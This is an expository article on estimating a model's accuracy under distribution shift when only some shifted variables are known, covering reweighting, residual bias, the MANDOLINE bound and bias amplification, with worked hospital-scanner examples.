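# Underspecified distribution shift: estimating and securing a model's reliability when only some of the changes in its data are known

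## Distribution shift when only some of the changes are known

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build and test a statistical model and the data the model receives in use. The *source* is the setting that supplies the labelled data, in which each case comes with its correct answer. The *target* is the setting where people will use the model. For example, a hospital might train a model to find pneumonia on chest scans of its own past patients, then pass it to a second hospital in another region. The second hospital's patients are older, but both hospitals record age, so the modeller can measure that difference and correct for it. The second hospital also has a different mix of scanners, which affects how well the model reads the images, and the modeller doesn't know this. A shift is *underspecified* when the modeller doesn't know about at least one of the differences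 that matter, so that correcting for the others leaves an error of unknown size.

Mismatches between source and target are common. Amos Storkey's opening chapter in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, gives two examples: a camera company that wants to sell its pattern-recognition software for other makes of camera, and a consultancy whose network-intrusion detector relies on four-year-old data. Storkey observes that textbook methods assume either that the two settings match or that a mismatch is harmless. Larger models still face this problem. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of large language models and related models, treats distribution shift as one of nine main concerns and includes it in its definition of reliability.

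Modellers usually check a model with a held-out test. They set aside a random part of the labelled data, train the model on the rest, and score it on the part they set aside. Because the split is random, both parts come from the same population, and the score is a fair estimate of performance on new cases from that population. If the pneumonia model scores 92% on held-out patients, that is good evidence of how well it will do on next year's patients at the first hospital, so long as nothing there changes, but weak evidence of how well it will do on patients at other hospitals.

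A bigger test set does not help either. In *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021) stress that extra data from the same place repeat the same systematic error. They consider testing on a separately collected dataset useful but no proof of safety, because independent studies can share the same gap if, for example, severely ill patients are hard for everyone to recruit.

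### Reweighting and what it assumes

When the modeller knows how the two populations differ, there is an old remedy. Suppose the two hospitals' figures look like this:

| Age group | Share of source patients | Share of target patients | Density ratio | Accuracy in source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 80% | 40% | 0.5 | 95% |
| 65 and over | 20% | 60% | 3 | 80% |

The first hospital's overall accuracy is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 80 = 92%. Using the second hospital's shares instead gives an estimate of 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 80 = 86%. This estimate requires the ages of the second hospital's patients but no labels from that hospital.

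One can do the same calculation patient by patient. The *density ratio* is the frequency of a kind of case in the target divided by its frequency in the source. *Reweighting*, also called importance weighting, weights each source case by this ratio, so each older patient counts three times and each younger patient counts half. In general, if x is the measured properties of a case, the estimate of target performance is the average over source cases of p_target(x) / p_source(x) × score. The weights average to one across the source, so the estimate stays on the same scale as the scores.

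The 86% figure assumes that the model is equally accurate at both hospitals on patients of the same age, such as 70-year-olds. This is an example of the *covariate shift assumption*, where "covariate" means a measured input. Under this assumption, outcomes depend on the measured variables in the same way in source and target, so p_source(y | x) = p_target(y | x) even though the frequencies of x differ. In the hospital example, y is whether the model got the patient right. Storkey gives the example of smoking and lung cancer. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke heavily, but someone whose smoking habits stay the same has the same risk of lung cancer as before (leaving passive smoking aside).

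A *conditional shift* is a change in outcomes among cases that are alike on all the measured variables. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) splits the total difference between two datasets into a shift in the measured variables (x) and a shift in the outcome given those variables (y given x). It describes the covariate shift assumption as assuming that there is no conditional shift.

In label shift, which Storkey calls prior probability shift, the frequency of the outcomes changes, by contrast, while cases with a given outcome look the same as before. Suppose fever rates stay at 80% among people with flu and 10% among people without it. In a quiet month, when 5% of patients have flu, a feverish patient has about a 30% chance of having it. In an epidemic, when 30% of patients have flu, the chance is about 77%. Because the chance of flu given a fever has changed, weighting patients by how common fever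 is would give the wrong answer. A modeller who knows the new rate of flu can get the right answer by using that rate in Bayes' rule.

Reweighting also needs *overlap*, the condition that every kind of case in the target also occurs in the source. Dockès and colleagues give the example of a heart-failure dataset that contains only men, which cannot be reweighted to represent women. The reverse situation is milder, since source cases with no counterpart in the target get a weight of zero, which reduces the effective sample size. Poor overlap also makes conditional shift hard to define. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of the shift in y given x is ill-defined when the two settings cover different ranges of x. In the heart-failure example, the source has no women, so it provides no relation between x and y for women to compare with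 the one in the target.

### From surveys to machine learning

Survey statisticians dealt with this problem first. Surveys often question some groups at higher rates than others by design, so a raw average of the answers misrepresents the population. In *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement from a Finite Universe*, Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson (1952) gave a general technique for samples with unequal selection probabilities. Their estimator, as given in the textbook chapter *Unequal probability sampling*, divides each sampled value by the unit's probability of being included in the sample. If a council questions one tenant in ten and one homeowner in a hundred, each tenant's answer represents ten tenants and each homeowner's answer represents a hundred homeowners.

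Those weights are density ratios up to a constant. The council knows its sampling rates because it chose them, but nobody chose the rates at which different kinds of patients come to each hospital. The modeller therefore has to estimate the ratio from data and decide which patient properties to include in it.

The usual reference for the machine-learning version is the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), which lists sample surveys among its applications. In a comment for the collection by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, Shimodaira recalled inventing the phrase "covariate shift" for the title and said that the weighting was not the paper's main contribution, since statisticians had long known that the way a sample is obtained distorts it.

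The paper shows that when the chosen family of models is too simple to express the true relation between inputs and outcomes, the best training weight in large samples is the density ratio. Equal weights are best if the family does contain the true relation. Dockès and colleagues saw much the same pattern when they predicted smoking status for participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, with training and test groups of different ages. Reweighting helped a simple linear model but hurt a flexible one, which had already learned the pattern for both young and old, so the weights only added noise. Even with a flexible model, weighting is still needed to *estimate* how well the finished model will do, because the hospital's 92% is the wrong number for an older population.

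### Sorting the differences

Two hospitals differ in many ways, most of them harmless to a model's reliability. *MANDOLINE* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2022), a method for estimating a model's performance on unlabelled target data, sorts the properties of a case into four groups, labelled g, h, a and b. For example, a food-delivery firm might have a model that predicts how long a bicycle courier will take, built on orders in Amsterdam, and want to use it in Lisbon.

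| Group | Shifts? | Relevant to the task? | In the modeller's account? | Delivery example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g | Yes | Yes | Yes | Length of the trip, which the firm logs |
| h | Yes | Yes | No | Steepness of the streets, which nobody in Amsterdam considered |
| a | Yes | No | Makes no difference | Language of the menu |
| b | No | Makes no difference | Makes no difference | Hour of the order, if people in both cities eat at the same times |

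Properties that shift are called *axes of shift*. Those in g are the *known axes*, and those in h are the *unmodelled axes*. Both are *relevant*, because the model's performance depends on them. In the hospital example, age is in g and scanner type is in h.

Chen and colleagues prove that weighting on g and h together would recover the true target performance, provided the relevant axes overlap. The weights can omit the properties in a and b, and often must omit those in a. If the firm included the language of the menu, no Amsterdam order would resemble any Lisbon order, so every weight would be zero and the firm would have no usable estimate, even though menu language has no effect on cycling speed. The example in their paper has the same structure, with one relevant feature that overlaps well and one irrelevant feature whose source and target ranges do not overlap.

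A property's letter describes its role in a task rather than its nature. Suppose the firm uses the same orders to build a filter for abusive customer messages. Language now matters most and moves from a to g, while trip length and steepness both fall into a. The hour of the order is in b only because of the two settings being compared. If the firm had collected its Amsterdam data at lunchtime and launched in Lisbon in the evening, the hour would have shifted. Because delivery times depend on traffic, the hour would then have moved to g or h for that task, depending on whether anyone noticed the shift. The model matters too. If scanner type had no bearing on who has pneumonia, and the model performed equally well on every scanner's images, the modeller could ignore scanner type.

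The division is also not unique. The modeller can always put the whole case into h and leave the other three groups empty, which is safe but useless. Chen and colleagues want h to hold as little information as possible, and the minimum depends on what the modeller knows.

A modeller uses known axes by writing *slices*, groups of cases picked out by a simple rule or an existing label. For example, all online comments containing the word "man" can stand in for comments that mention men. Chen and colleagues call a set of slices *fully specified* when h is empty and *underspecified* otherwise. They call it *noisy* when the rules put some cases in the wrong group and *perfect* when they do not. Either fault can occur without the other. A crude word search is noisy but fully specified if it targets the only axis that shifted, while slices based on a hospital's flawless record of birth dates are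 free of noise but still underspecified if the scanners are missing.

D'Amour and colleagues (2020) use "underspecification" in another sense in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models with equally strong held-out scores in the training setting, so the data don't determine which model to choose. In an underspecified shift, the modeller doesn't fully know how the target differs from the training data, and this problem remains even when there is only one model to judge.

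### Unnamed properties and unrecorded ones

An axis can be unmodelled either because nobody named it, even though the input contains the information, or because the record does not contain it. For example, scanners often leave a characteristic grain in their images, so a modeller who thought to look for it could sort the scans by scanner without collecting new data. If the model works from a short table of measurements taken from the scans, the grain is gone and the modeller cannot work out from the table which scanner was used.

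The framework of Chen and colleagues covers only unnamed properties. Their h could in principle be computed from the input, and they explicitly assume that outcomes given the *whole* input are the same in source and target. An unrecorded property can break that assumption. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations* (2020) gives the example of a model that predicts heart disease from features such as obesity, and is trained on the general population but then used on recent smokers in a rehabilitation centre.

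Suppose that, among obese people everywhere, 30% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have heart disease. If a fifth of obese people in the general population smoke, the rate among obese people there is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 10 = 14%. In the rehabilitation centre everybody smokes, so the rate is 30%. If the data record smoking, this is a pure covariate shift, because the share of smokers changes but the risks for smokers and non-smokers stay the same. If smoking is not recorded, it is a conditional shift, because people who look identical in the data have about twice the rate of heart disease in the centre as in the general population. Reweighting on obesity cannot correct this, because the rates differ among people who are equally obese.

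If c is the unrecorded property, p(y | x) is the sum over c of p(y | x, c) × p(c | x). The first factor can stay fixed while the second changes, and p(y | x) then usually changes too. If smoking were equally common among obese people in both places, p(y | x) would be the same for them in both. It would also be the same if the recorded data showed exactly who smoked, because p(c | x) would then be one or zero for each person wherever they lived. Storkey similarly notes that when data mix several sources, such as products from different factories, the easier it is to tell the sources apart from the inputs, the less need there is to model the change in their proportions. The covariate shift assumption can therefore still hold for a modeller who uses a whole image that shows which scanner produced it, but may not hold for one who uses a table of measurements.

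The way cases enter a dataset can cause the same problem. Dockès and colleagues simulate a model that estimates the volume of a tumour from a CT image, where brightness depends on both the tumour and the dose of contrast agent, the dye that makes tissue visible. Discarding poor images leaves the relation between image and tumour unchanged, because the selection depends only on the image. But if patients with a low dose are less likely to enter the dataset, the patients in it had more dye on average, so a given brightness goes with a smaller tumour than it would in the target population. Researchers can't detect this change from the images unless someone also recorded the dose.

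The same two populations can satisfy the covariate shift assumption for one set of variables and violate it for another. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (2022) proves this for records with missing values. Suppose two clinics leave blood pressure blank at different rates, and the software stores a blank as zero. A zero then means different things in the two clinics. Adding a column that marks which entries were blank makes the assumption hold again, as long as the blanks fall at random or depend only on variables that both clinics record in full.

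A longer list tends to make the assumption more believable, but it also makes overlap harder to get, since fewer source cases match any given target case. Shai Ben-David, a learning theorist who also commented in the collection by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, calls the assumption practically vacuous for rich inputs unless one also restricts how labels may depend on them. The same image will almost never turn up in both samples, so a source sample with only positive labels and a target sample with only negative ones could both follow a single fixed rule. They would satisfy the assumption, but the source labels would be useless for predicting the target labels. Listing only age makes overlap easy, since both hospitals have plenty of 70-year-olds, but there is little reason to suppose that the model does equally well on 70-year-olds at both hospitals when different machines took the scans.

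## Reweighting on the known axes and calculating the bias that remains

When the two hospitals use different scanners, reweighting on age alone can leave an error, and a short formula gives its size. To illustrate the formula, we replace the earlier figures, which covered only age, with the ones below. They sort scans by the patient's age and by whether the scanner is a fixed machine in the radiology department or a portable one that staff wheel to the bedside. In this example, nobody has compared the two hospitals' scanners.

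| Kind of scan | Model's accuracy | Share of source scans | Share of target scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65, fixed scanner | 95% | 72% | 20% |
| Under 65, portable scanner | 80% | 8% | 20% |
| 65 and over, fixed scanner | 90% | 18% | 30% |
| 65 and over, portable scanner | 70% | 2% | 30% |

At the source, 20% of patients are 65 or over, and portable machines take 10% of the scans in each age group. At the target, those figures are 60% and 50%. The modeller sees only the age groups. At the source, accuracy is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 80 = 93.5% on younger patients and 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 70 = 88% on older ones.

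| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the source | 0.8 × 93.5 + 0.2 × 88 | 92.4% |
| Estimate after reweighting on age | 0.4 × 93.5 + 0.6 × 88 | 90.2% |
| True accuracy at the target | 0.2 × 95 + 0.2 × 80 + 0.3 × 90 + 0.3 × 70 | 83.0% |

Without reweighting, the estimate is 9.4 points too high. Reweighting on age removes 2.2 points and leaves 7.2. The second hospital would expect about 10 wrong readings per 100 scans and get 17. The weights match the target's ages exactly, so the 7.2 points are *residual bias*, the error that remains after perfect reweighting on the known axes.

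### The residual bias formula

Let g stand for the known axes (here age) and h for the unmodelled ones (here scanner type). Let p_s and p_t be shares in the source and the target, and let m(g, h) be the model's mean performance on cases with a given g and h, so that m(65 and over, portable) is 70%. The true target performance averages m over the target's mix of cases:

truth = Σ_g p_t(g) Σ_h p_t(h | g) m(g, h)

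Reweighting multiplies each source case by p_t(g) / p_s(g). The source's own share p_s(g) then cancels, but the mix of h within each g stays as it was in the source:

estimate = Σ_g p_s(g) × [p_t(g) / p_s(g)] × Σ_h p_s(h | g) m(g, h) = Σ_g p_t(g) Σ_h p_s(h | g) m(g, h)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the residual bias:

truth − estimate = Σ_g p_t(g) Σ_h [p_t(h | g) − p_s(h | g)] m(g, h)

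Chen and colleagues reach the absolute value of this expression partway through the proof of their error bound, before they simplify it.

In the hospital example, the portable share rises by 0.4 in each age group and the fixed share falls by 0.4. For younger patients the inner sum is 0.4 × 80 − 0.4 × 95 = −6 points, and for older patients it is 0.4 × 70 − 0.4 × 90 = −8 points. Weighting these by the target's age shares gives 0.4 × (−6) + 0.6 × (−8) = −7.2 points. The minus sign means the estimate is too high.

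With only two types of scanner, the inner sum is the change in the portable share times the accuracy gap between the scanners. The gap is 15 points for younger patients and 20 for older ones, or 18 on average at the target's ages, so every 10-point rise in the portable share adds 1.8 points of error. *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (2026) gives a formula of the same form for applying a clinical trial's results to a different population. The bias from an unmeasured property is the average of the product of two quantities: how strongly the property changes the treatment's effect, and how far its average level differs between trial and target among people who are alike on everything measured. The bias is zero if either quantity is zero for everyone. The same identity can bound the bias when nobody has measured the property.

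If h has many values, such as thirty models of scanner, the inner sum is the covariance, across source scans of patients in the same age group, between a scanner's density ratio p_t(h | g) / p_s(h | g) and the model's accuracy on that scanner. The mix of scanners can therefore change a great deal without causing bias, as long as the model is as accurate on the scanners that became more common as on those that became less common.

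The derivation's only assumption is that m(g, h) is the same in both settings. Suppose the target's portable machines are also badly calibrated, so that accuracy on older patients' portable scans is 60% there instead of 70%. Those scans make up 30% of the target, so the estimate is too high by a further 3 points. In general, when m differs between the settings, the formula needs the extra term Σ p_t(g, h) × [m_t(g, h) − m_s(g, h)], where m_t and m_s are the mean performances in target and source. Alternatively, counting calibration as part of h makes the assumption hold again. The formula is true of any shift if h is broad enough, but nobody can then list everything that h contains. The arithmetic is the same whether h can be computed from the input or appears in no record.

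The formula also applies where overlap fails. If the first hospital had no portable scanners, the reweighted estimate would be 92% and the residual bias 9 points. Learning about the second hospital's scanners would not help the modeller correct this bias, because the source data would contain no portable images on which to measure the model's accuracy.

### When the residual bias is zero

The residual bias disappears if the mix of h within each g is the same in both settings, even if the overall mix of h changes. Suppose that at both hospitals portable machines take 5% of younger patients' scans and 20% of older patients' scans. The overall portable share rises from 8% at the source to 14% at the target only because the target's patients are older. Weighting on age reproduces this rise exactly, so the modeller gets the right answer even without considering scanner type.

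A partial link between the known and unmodelled axes can also help. *Causal effect on a target population* (2021) reports a simulation in which two variables changed a treatment's effect equally strongly. Leaving out the one that was correlated with measured variables did less harm than leaving out an independent variable of the same strength would have.

But the link can also make the correction overshoot. If the source's portable shares stay at 5% and 20% but the target uses portable machines for 8% of scans at every age, the overall portable share is 8% at both hospitals, and comparing only the totals would show no shift in scanners. Weighting up the older source patients also weights up their portable scans, which raises the portable share in the reweighted data to 14%. The true accuracy at the target is 90.6%, so the unweighted estimate of 92.6% is 2.0 points too high and the reweighted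 estimate of 89.3% is 1.3 points too low. In the simulations of *Sensitivity analysis for an unobserved moderator in RCT-to-target-population generalization of treatment effects* (2016), weighting on one variable also shifted a correlated one, and at a high enough correlation the bias reached zero and then changed sign.

The bias is also zero if h makes no difference to performance among cases with the same g. For example, the model could do worse on portable scans overall only because frail older patients get more of them. If it did equally well on both scanners at each age, a change in scanners would cause no error in the estimate once the modeller had weighted on age.

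Finally, errors can cancel. Suppose the portable share goes from 10% at every age to 30% among younger patients and zero among older ones in the target. The rise among younger patients lowers accuracy by 0.4 × 0.2 × 15 = 1.2 points, and the fall among older patients raises it by 0.6 × 0.1 × 20 = 1.2 points. The reweighted estimate of 90.2% is then exactly right, even though scanners affect accuracy and their mix has shifted in both groups. But if the share of older patients in the target grew from 60% to 70%, the estimate would be off by half a point, with no change in how either age group is scanned. A modeller therefore can't tell from a single match between the estimate and the true accuracy whether the unmodelled axes are harmless or their effects happen to cancel.

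*Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026) calls reweighting natural and powerful when the shift is systematic, stable and well captured by the measured variables, but its results suggest that differences can remain after reweighting.

### Chen and colleagues' error bound

The residual bias is the error of a modeller with unlimited data. Someone with a finite sample also has sampling error, and someone who uses crude rules to sort cases into groups has a further error from the rules. Theorem 1 of Chen and colleagues puts an upper limit on the sum of all three:

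|truth − estimate| ≤ unmodelled shift + slice noise + sampling error

It holds with probability at least 1 − ε, where the modeller chooses ε. Performance must lie on a scale from 0 to 1, and the modeller must split the n labelled source cases in half, using one half to learn the weights and the other to score the model.

The **unmodelled shift** term is Σ_g p_t(g) Σ_h |p_t(h | g) − p_s(h | g)|. It resembles the residual bias formula, but it leaves out performance and uses absolute differences. In the hospital example, within each age group, the difference is 0.4 for the portable scanners and 0.4 for the fixed ones, so the term is 0.8. The true bias is 0.072. The term captures the source of the error but barely limits its size, because with an estimate of 90.2%, a limit of 80 points in either direction allows any true accuracy above 10.2%.

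Most of the slack comes from the step in the proof where Chen and colleagues move the absolute value inside the sum. In the hospital example, this raises the exact value of 0.072 to 0.664, because it counts the gain in portable scans and the loss of fixed scans as separate errors when they nearly offset each other. They then replace performance by its maximum of 1, which raises 0.664 to 0.8. A model that scored 90% on every scanner would have no residual bias, but its unmodelled-shift term would still be 0.8.

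One can safely halve the term because shares add up to one, so the gains equal the losses. If performance lies between 0 and 1, the bias can't exceed the gains alone, which are 0.4 here. A useful bound also requires a limit on how much the scanner can change accuracy. If the modeller knew that the scanner never changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, the bound would be 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, close to the true bias of 0.072.

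**Slice noise.** Suppose a hospital's files lacked birth dates, and the modeller used the word "retired" in the notes as a noisy slice for patients of 65 and over. Chen and colleagues' method lets the user correct for the noise with a small table for each slice and each setting, giving the chance that a patient really is 65 or over when the word is present and when it is absent. The slice-noise term depends on the errors in those tables:

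r M Σ_i [η_t,max(i) / (1 − η_t,min(i)) + η_s,max(i) / (1 − η_s,min(i))]

The sum runs over the slices with faulty tables, and η_max and η_min are the largest and smallest relative errors in each table, for target (t) and source (s). M is the largest density ratio on the known axes, which is 3 for older patients in the hospital example. The factor r grows with the errors in the tables. If the tables are right, r is 1 and the term is zero, even though the slices themselves are noisy. With one faulty slice and errors between zero and 10% in both hospitals, r is 1.1 and the term is 1.1 × 3 × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.66, which is again a worst case. In one of the team's experiments on toxic comments, simple word searches gave about as good an estimate as the true labels.

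**Sampling error.** The last term is M̂ (c + 1) √(log(4/ε) / n), where M̂ is the largest estimated weight and c is a constant that depends on the source data and the performance measure. For a largest weight of 3 and an ε of 5%, the term is at least 0.20 with 1,000 labelled scans and at least 0.02 with 100,000. It grows in proportion to the largest weight. If only 2% of source patients were 65 or over, each would need a weight of 30, and the modeller would need a hundred times as many scans to keep the term the same size.

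Weighting on the whole input would make the unmodelled-shift and slice-noise terms zero, but the weights would be much larger. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work on a shift between two normal distributions in which the variance of the weights is infinite. A biased estimate from a few well-chosen axes may therefore be better than an unbiased one that varies greatly from sample to sample.

### Why more data do not help

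Sampling error is the only one of the three terms that contains n. As the labelled source data grow, the estimate converges to 90.2%. The following table gives the usual 95% confidence interval around the reweighted estimate for a modeller who knows the target's ages exactly.

| Labelled source scans | Approximate 95% interval | Contains the true 83.0%? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 81.4% to 99.0% | Yes |
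| 1,000 | 87.4% to 93.0% | No |
| 10,000 | 89.3% to 91.1% | No |
| 100,000 | 89.9% to 90.5% | No |

The interval from 100 scans contains the true value only because it is so wide. The interval from 1,000 scans misses it, and further scans just narrow the interval around the wrong number. The typical total error is the square root of the squared bias plus the squared standard error. With 1,000 scans that is √(7.2² + 1.4²), or about 7.3 points, and no number of scans can bring it below 7.2. The additional 99,000 scans in the last row reduce it by about a tenth of a point.

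They also make the result look more trustworthy. A standard confidence interval covers only the variation between samples from the same source, so a hospital that reads 89.9% to 90.5% as the likely range of the model's accuracy there will be overconfident. To reduce the remaining bias, the modeller needs different information, such as a record of the scanners or some labelled scans from the second hospital.

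### When reweighting makes the estimate worse

So far, reweighting on age has usually brought the estimate closer to the truth, because age and scanner type both made the target harder. Now suppose the second hospital still has older patients but has better machines, so portable scans fall from 50% at the source to 10% at the target. The accuracies and the ages at each hospital are the same as before.

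| | Portable scans rise from 10% to 50% | Portable scans fall from 50% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the source | 92.4% | 86.0% |
| Estimate after reweighting on age | 90.2% | 83.0% |
| True accuracy at the target | 83.0% | 90.2% |
| Error before reweighting | 9.4 points | 4.2 points |
| Error after reweighting | 7.2 points | 7.2 points |

In the right-hand column, the older patients lower accuracy and the better scanners raise it. The unweighted estimate ignores both changes, and the resulting errors partly cancel. Reweighting on age removes only the age error, so nothing offsets the scanner error and the total error grows from 4.2 points to 7.2.

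The correction is the change that reweighting makes to the estimate, and the residual bias is the truth minus the reweighted estimate. Reweighting increases the error whenever the two have opposite signs and the residual bias is more than half the size of the correction. Here the correction is −3.0 points, so reweighting increases the error if the residual bias is above +1.5 points. A fall of a little over 8 points in the portable share produces a bias that large.

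The modeller can calculate the correction but doesn't know the sign of the residual bias. If the residual bias is as likely to be positive as negative, reweighting is the better policy, because it lowers the expected squared error by the square of the correction. There is a case against reweighting only if the modeller has some reason to think that the two shifts offset each other. For example, a hospital that treats many older, harder cases may have bought better scanners because it treats them. Correcting only for a known difficulty can mislead when people have adapted to it in ways the data do not record.

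If the share of portable scans falls less sharply, from 50% to exactly one third, the effects of age and scanners cancel.

| Axes used for reweighting | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | None |
| Age only | 83.0% | 3.0 points too low |
| Scanner type only | 88.7% | 2.7 points too high |
| Age and scanner type | 86.0% | None |

A modeller who started with no axes and added them one at a time would have the right answer at first, a wrong one after adding the first axis, whichever it was, and then the right answer again.

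The same pattern occurs in research on treatment effects, which aims to find out how much of the difference between treated and untreated people is due to the treatment. A *confounder* is a property that influences both who gets the treatment and how they fare, such as the severity of an illness. Researchers adjust for confounders by comparing people who are alike on them. *ConfoundingSHAP* (Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues, 2026) is a method for working out how much each measured variable contributes to confounding. The paper includes a constructed case with two yes-or-no variables and a treatment that does nothing. The treated and the untreated both have an average outcome of −1, so the raw comparison correctly gives an effect of zero, as does adjusting for both variables. But adjusting for the first alone gives a false effect of about 0.096, and adjusting for the second alone gives about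 0.333.

Brockschmidt and colleagues conclude that a bias of zero can mean either that the adjustment is sufficient or that the remaining confounding happens to cancel out. In their example, unlike the hospital one, both partial adjustments err in the same direction. But in both examples, adjusting for only some of the variables could make the bias larger or smaller than it would be with no adjustment, and the number of variables on the list doesn't determine which.

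### Variables that amplify bias

In the examples above, reweighting on age did harm by removing one of two errors that had offset each other. Adjusting for a variable can also do harm when that variable caused no error. Bhattacharya and Vogt, and separately Wooldridge, found this in linear models of treatment effects. *On a Class of Bias-Amplifying Variables that Endanger Effect Estimates* (Pearl, 2010) gives a simple derivation and an explanation.

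Suppose researchers want to know what a drug does. Sicker patients take more of it, but nobody has recorded how sick they are, so severity is an unmeasured confounder. Patients also take more of the drug if their local clinic stocks it, which is otherwise unrelated to their health. Stocking is then an *instrumental variable*: it affects the treatment, affects the outcome only through the treatment, and is unrelated to the confounder. Across all patients, differences in dose are due partly to stocking and partly to severity. Comparing only patients whose clinics have the same stocking policy removes the differences due to stocking, which don't bias the comparison, so severity accounts for more of the differences that remain. Adjusting for stocking therefore increases the bias in the estimated effect of the drug.

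Pearl's linear model puts a number on this. Scale every variable to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. Let c1 be the effect of the confounder on the treatment, c2 its effect on the outcome, and c3 the effect of the instrument on the treatment. Without adjustment, the bias is c1 × c2. After adjustment for the instrument, it is

c1 × c2 / (1 − c3²)

which is larger in size whenever there is any bias to begin with and c3 isn't zero. If c1 and c2 are both 0.5 and c3 is 0.8, the bias rises from 0.25 to 0.69. The better the variable predicts treatment, the more it amplifies the bias.

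Even a genuine confounder can act this way. Suppose the drug-stocking clinics also give slightly better care, so stocking has an effect c4 on the outcome. The unadjusted bias is then c1 × c2 + c3 × c4. Adjusting for stocking removes the second term but amplifies the first. When all the effects are positive, adjustment helps only if c4 / c3 is at least c1 × c2 / (1 − c3²). With the numbers above, c4 would have to be about 0.56 or more. If it were 0.3, adjusting would raise the bias from 0.49 to 0.69.

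Stokes, Steele and Shrier (2020), in *Causal Simulation Experiments*, showed how much adjustment can amplify bias. They simulated a treatment with a true effect of 0.7, a hidden confounder, and ten measured variables. Adjusting for the ten variables raised the bias from 0.43 to 0.73, even though they explained 90% of the confounder's variance. The adjusted estimate was farther from the truth than the raw one in 4,990 of 5,000 runs, and it had the wrong sign in nearly 65%. Stokes and colleagues chose this case to make a point. Earlier simulations of clinical settings had suggested that amplification matters less in practice, a conclusion that Stokes and colleagues attribute partly to the design of those simulations.

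Adjusting for an instrument doesn't always amplify bias. Pearl shows that in non-linear models it can also shrink the bias, or create some where there was none. Ding, VanderWeele and Robins (2017), in *Instrumental variables as bias amplifiers with general outcome and confounding*, prove that amplification occurs in a wide class of models with a yes-or-no treatment, provided that certain effects all run in one direction, and they also give a counterexample. When they drew the probabilities in a simple model at random a million times, the adjusted estimate was worse than the unadjusted one in about 68% of draws. In real data on schooling and family size, adjusting for the instrument moved their estimate only from 1.77 to 1.76. In real data on small classes and reading scores, it moved the estimate from 6.00 to 2.97, away from the 8.73 that a separate instrumental-variable analysis gave, although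 all three figures have wide margins of error.

### How far the analogy with treatment effects holds

All of these results concern the effect of a treatment, whereas the modeller wants to know an average accuracy. But one of the quantities that Ding and colleagues study, the effect of a treatment on the people who received it, involves the same calculation. To estimate it, researchers need to know how the treated would have fared without treatment, so they reweight the untreated to match the treated on the measured variables and use the average outcome of the reweighted group. The hospital modeller does the same with the source in place of the untreated, the target in place of the treated, and accuracy in place of the outcome, and the estimate has the same residual bias. An unmeasured confounder corresponds to an unmodelled axis, and an instrument corresponds to a property that shifts but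 doesn't affect the model's performance.

The hospital example can show the amplification directly. We consider only older patients, so that age plays no part, in a region with two hospitals. The target hospital is in the north and has the region's ward for patients too frail to leave their beds, who need portable scans. A patient's address does not affect how well the model reads the scan.

| Older patients | Model's accuracy | Per 100 at the source | Per 100 at the target |
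|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in the south, fixed scanner | 90% | 45 | 5 |
| Lives in the north, fixed scanner | 90% | 25 | 25 |
| Lives in the south, portable scanner | 70% | 25 | 25 |
| Lives in the north, portable scanner | 70% | 5 | 45 |

Accuracy is 84% at the source and 76% at the target, so the unweighted estimate is 8 points too high. In the target, 70% of patients live in the north, against 30% in the source, so the modeller reweights on address. But frail northerners mostly went to the northern hospital, so the northerners at the source are mainly people who were well enough to travel and had fixed scans. Counting them more heavily lowers the share of portable scans from 30% to about 22%, further from the target's 70%. The estimate rises to 85.5%, and the error grows from 8 points to 9.5.

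This harm depends on a link between address and scanner type within the source. If 30% of the source's scans had been portable in both the north and the south, reweighting on address would have left the estimate at 84%. Pearl's factor of 1 / (1 − c3²) doesn't give the size of the amplification here, because it describes the slope of a line in a linear model where the treatment varies by degrees, whereas a scan belongs to one hospital or the other. The simulation by Stokes and colleagues has the same limitation, and the 68% reported by Ding and colleagues is a share of randomly drawn models, not an estimate of how often a real pair of hospitals would behave this way. The modeller can still conclude from this work that a strong difference between source and target isn't by itself a reason to reweight on it.

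Reweighting on an irrelevant axis makes the estimate noisier even when it leaves the bias unchanged, because uneven weights use the data less efficiently. In the hospital example, the weights for age are 0.5 and 3, and their mean square is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 9 = 2, so 1,000 weighted scans give roughly as much information as 500 unweighted ones. That loss is worth accepting for age, which affects accuracy. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) calculates the loss from irrelevant properties in a model of predictor training. Each irrelevant property that shifts multiplies the main part of the error by 1 + τ²/3, where τ is the size of its shift. At τ = 0.5, one such property increases that part of the error by only about 8%, but ten more than double it.

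Pearl recommends choosing variables that are important to the outcome and discarding those that strongly predict treatment but hardly affect the outcome. Similarly, the modeller can start with the properties that affect the model's accuracy and then check which of them differ between the hospitals. When it is unclear whether to include a variable, Ding and colleagues suggest running the analysis with and without it. If the two results are close, the variable is not amplifying the bias much, although the bias from everything else may be as large as before. If they are far apart, as the 84% and 85.5% might be for a hospital with a strict threshold, the modeller needs to find out what else distinguishes the source's northern patients from its southern ones.

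## Choosing which axes to reweight on

The modeller must specify the axes before reweighting. In practice, they list properties that might matter, define a slice for each, check that the source has enough cases in each slice, estimate the weights, and then add or drop slices. This requires a sample of the target's cases but not their labels.

### Listing and screening candidates

The easiest axes to find are already in the metadata, such as a patient's age or the make of a camera. People who know the task can suggest more. For example, someone who works with film reviews might suspect that negation causes errors in a sentiment model, and can define a slice by searching for the word "not". The modeller can also group cases by the model's prediction or its uncertainty. These slices require no knowledge of the subject, so they are useful when nobody can say what has changed.

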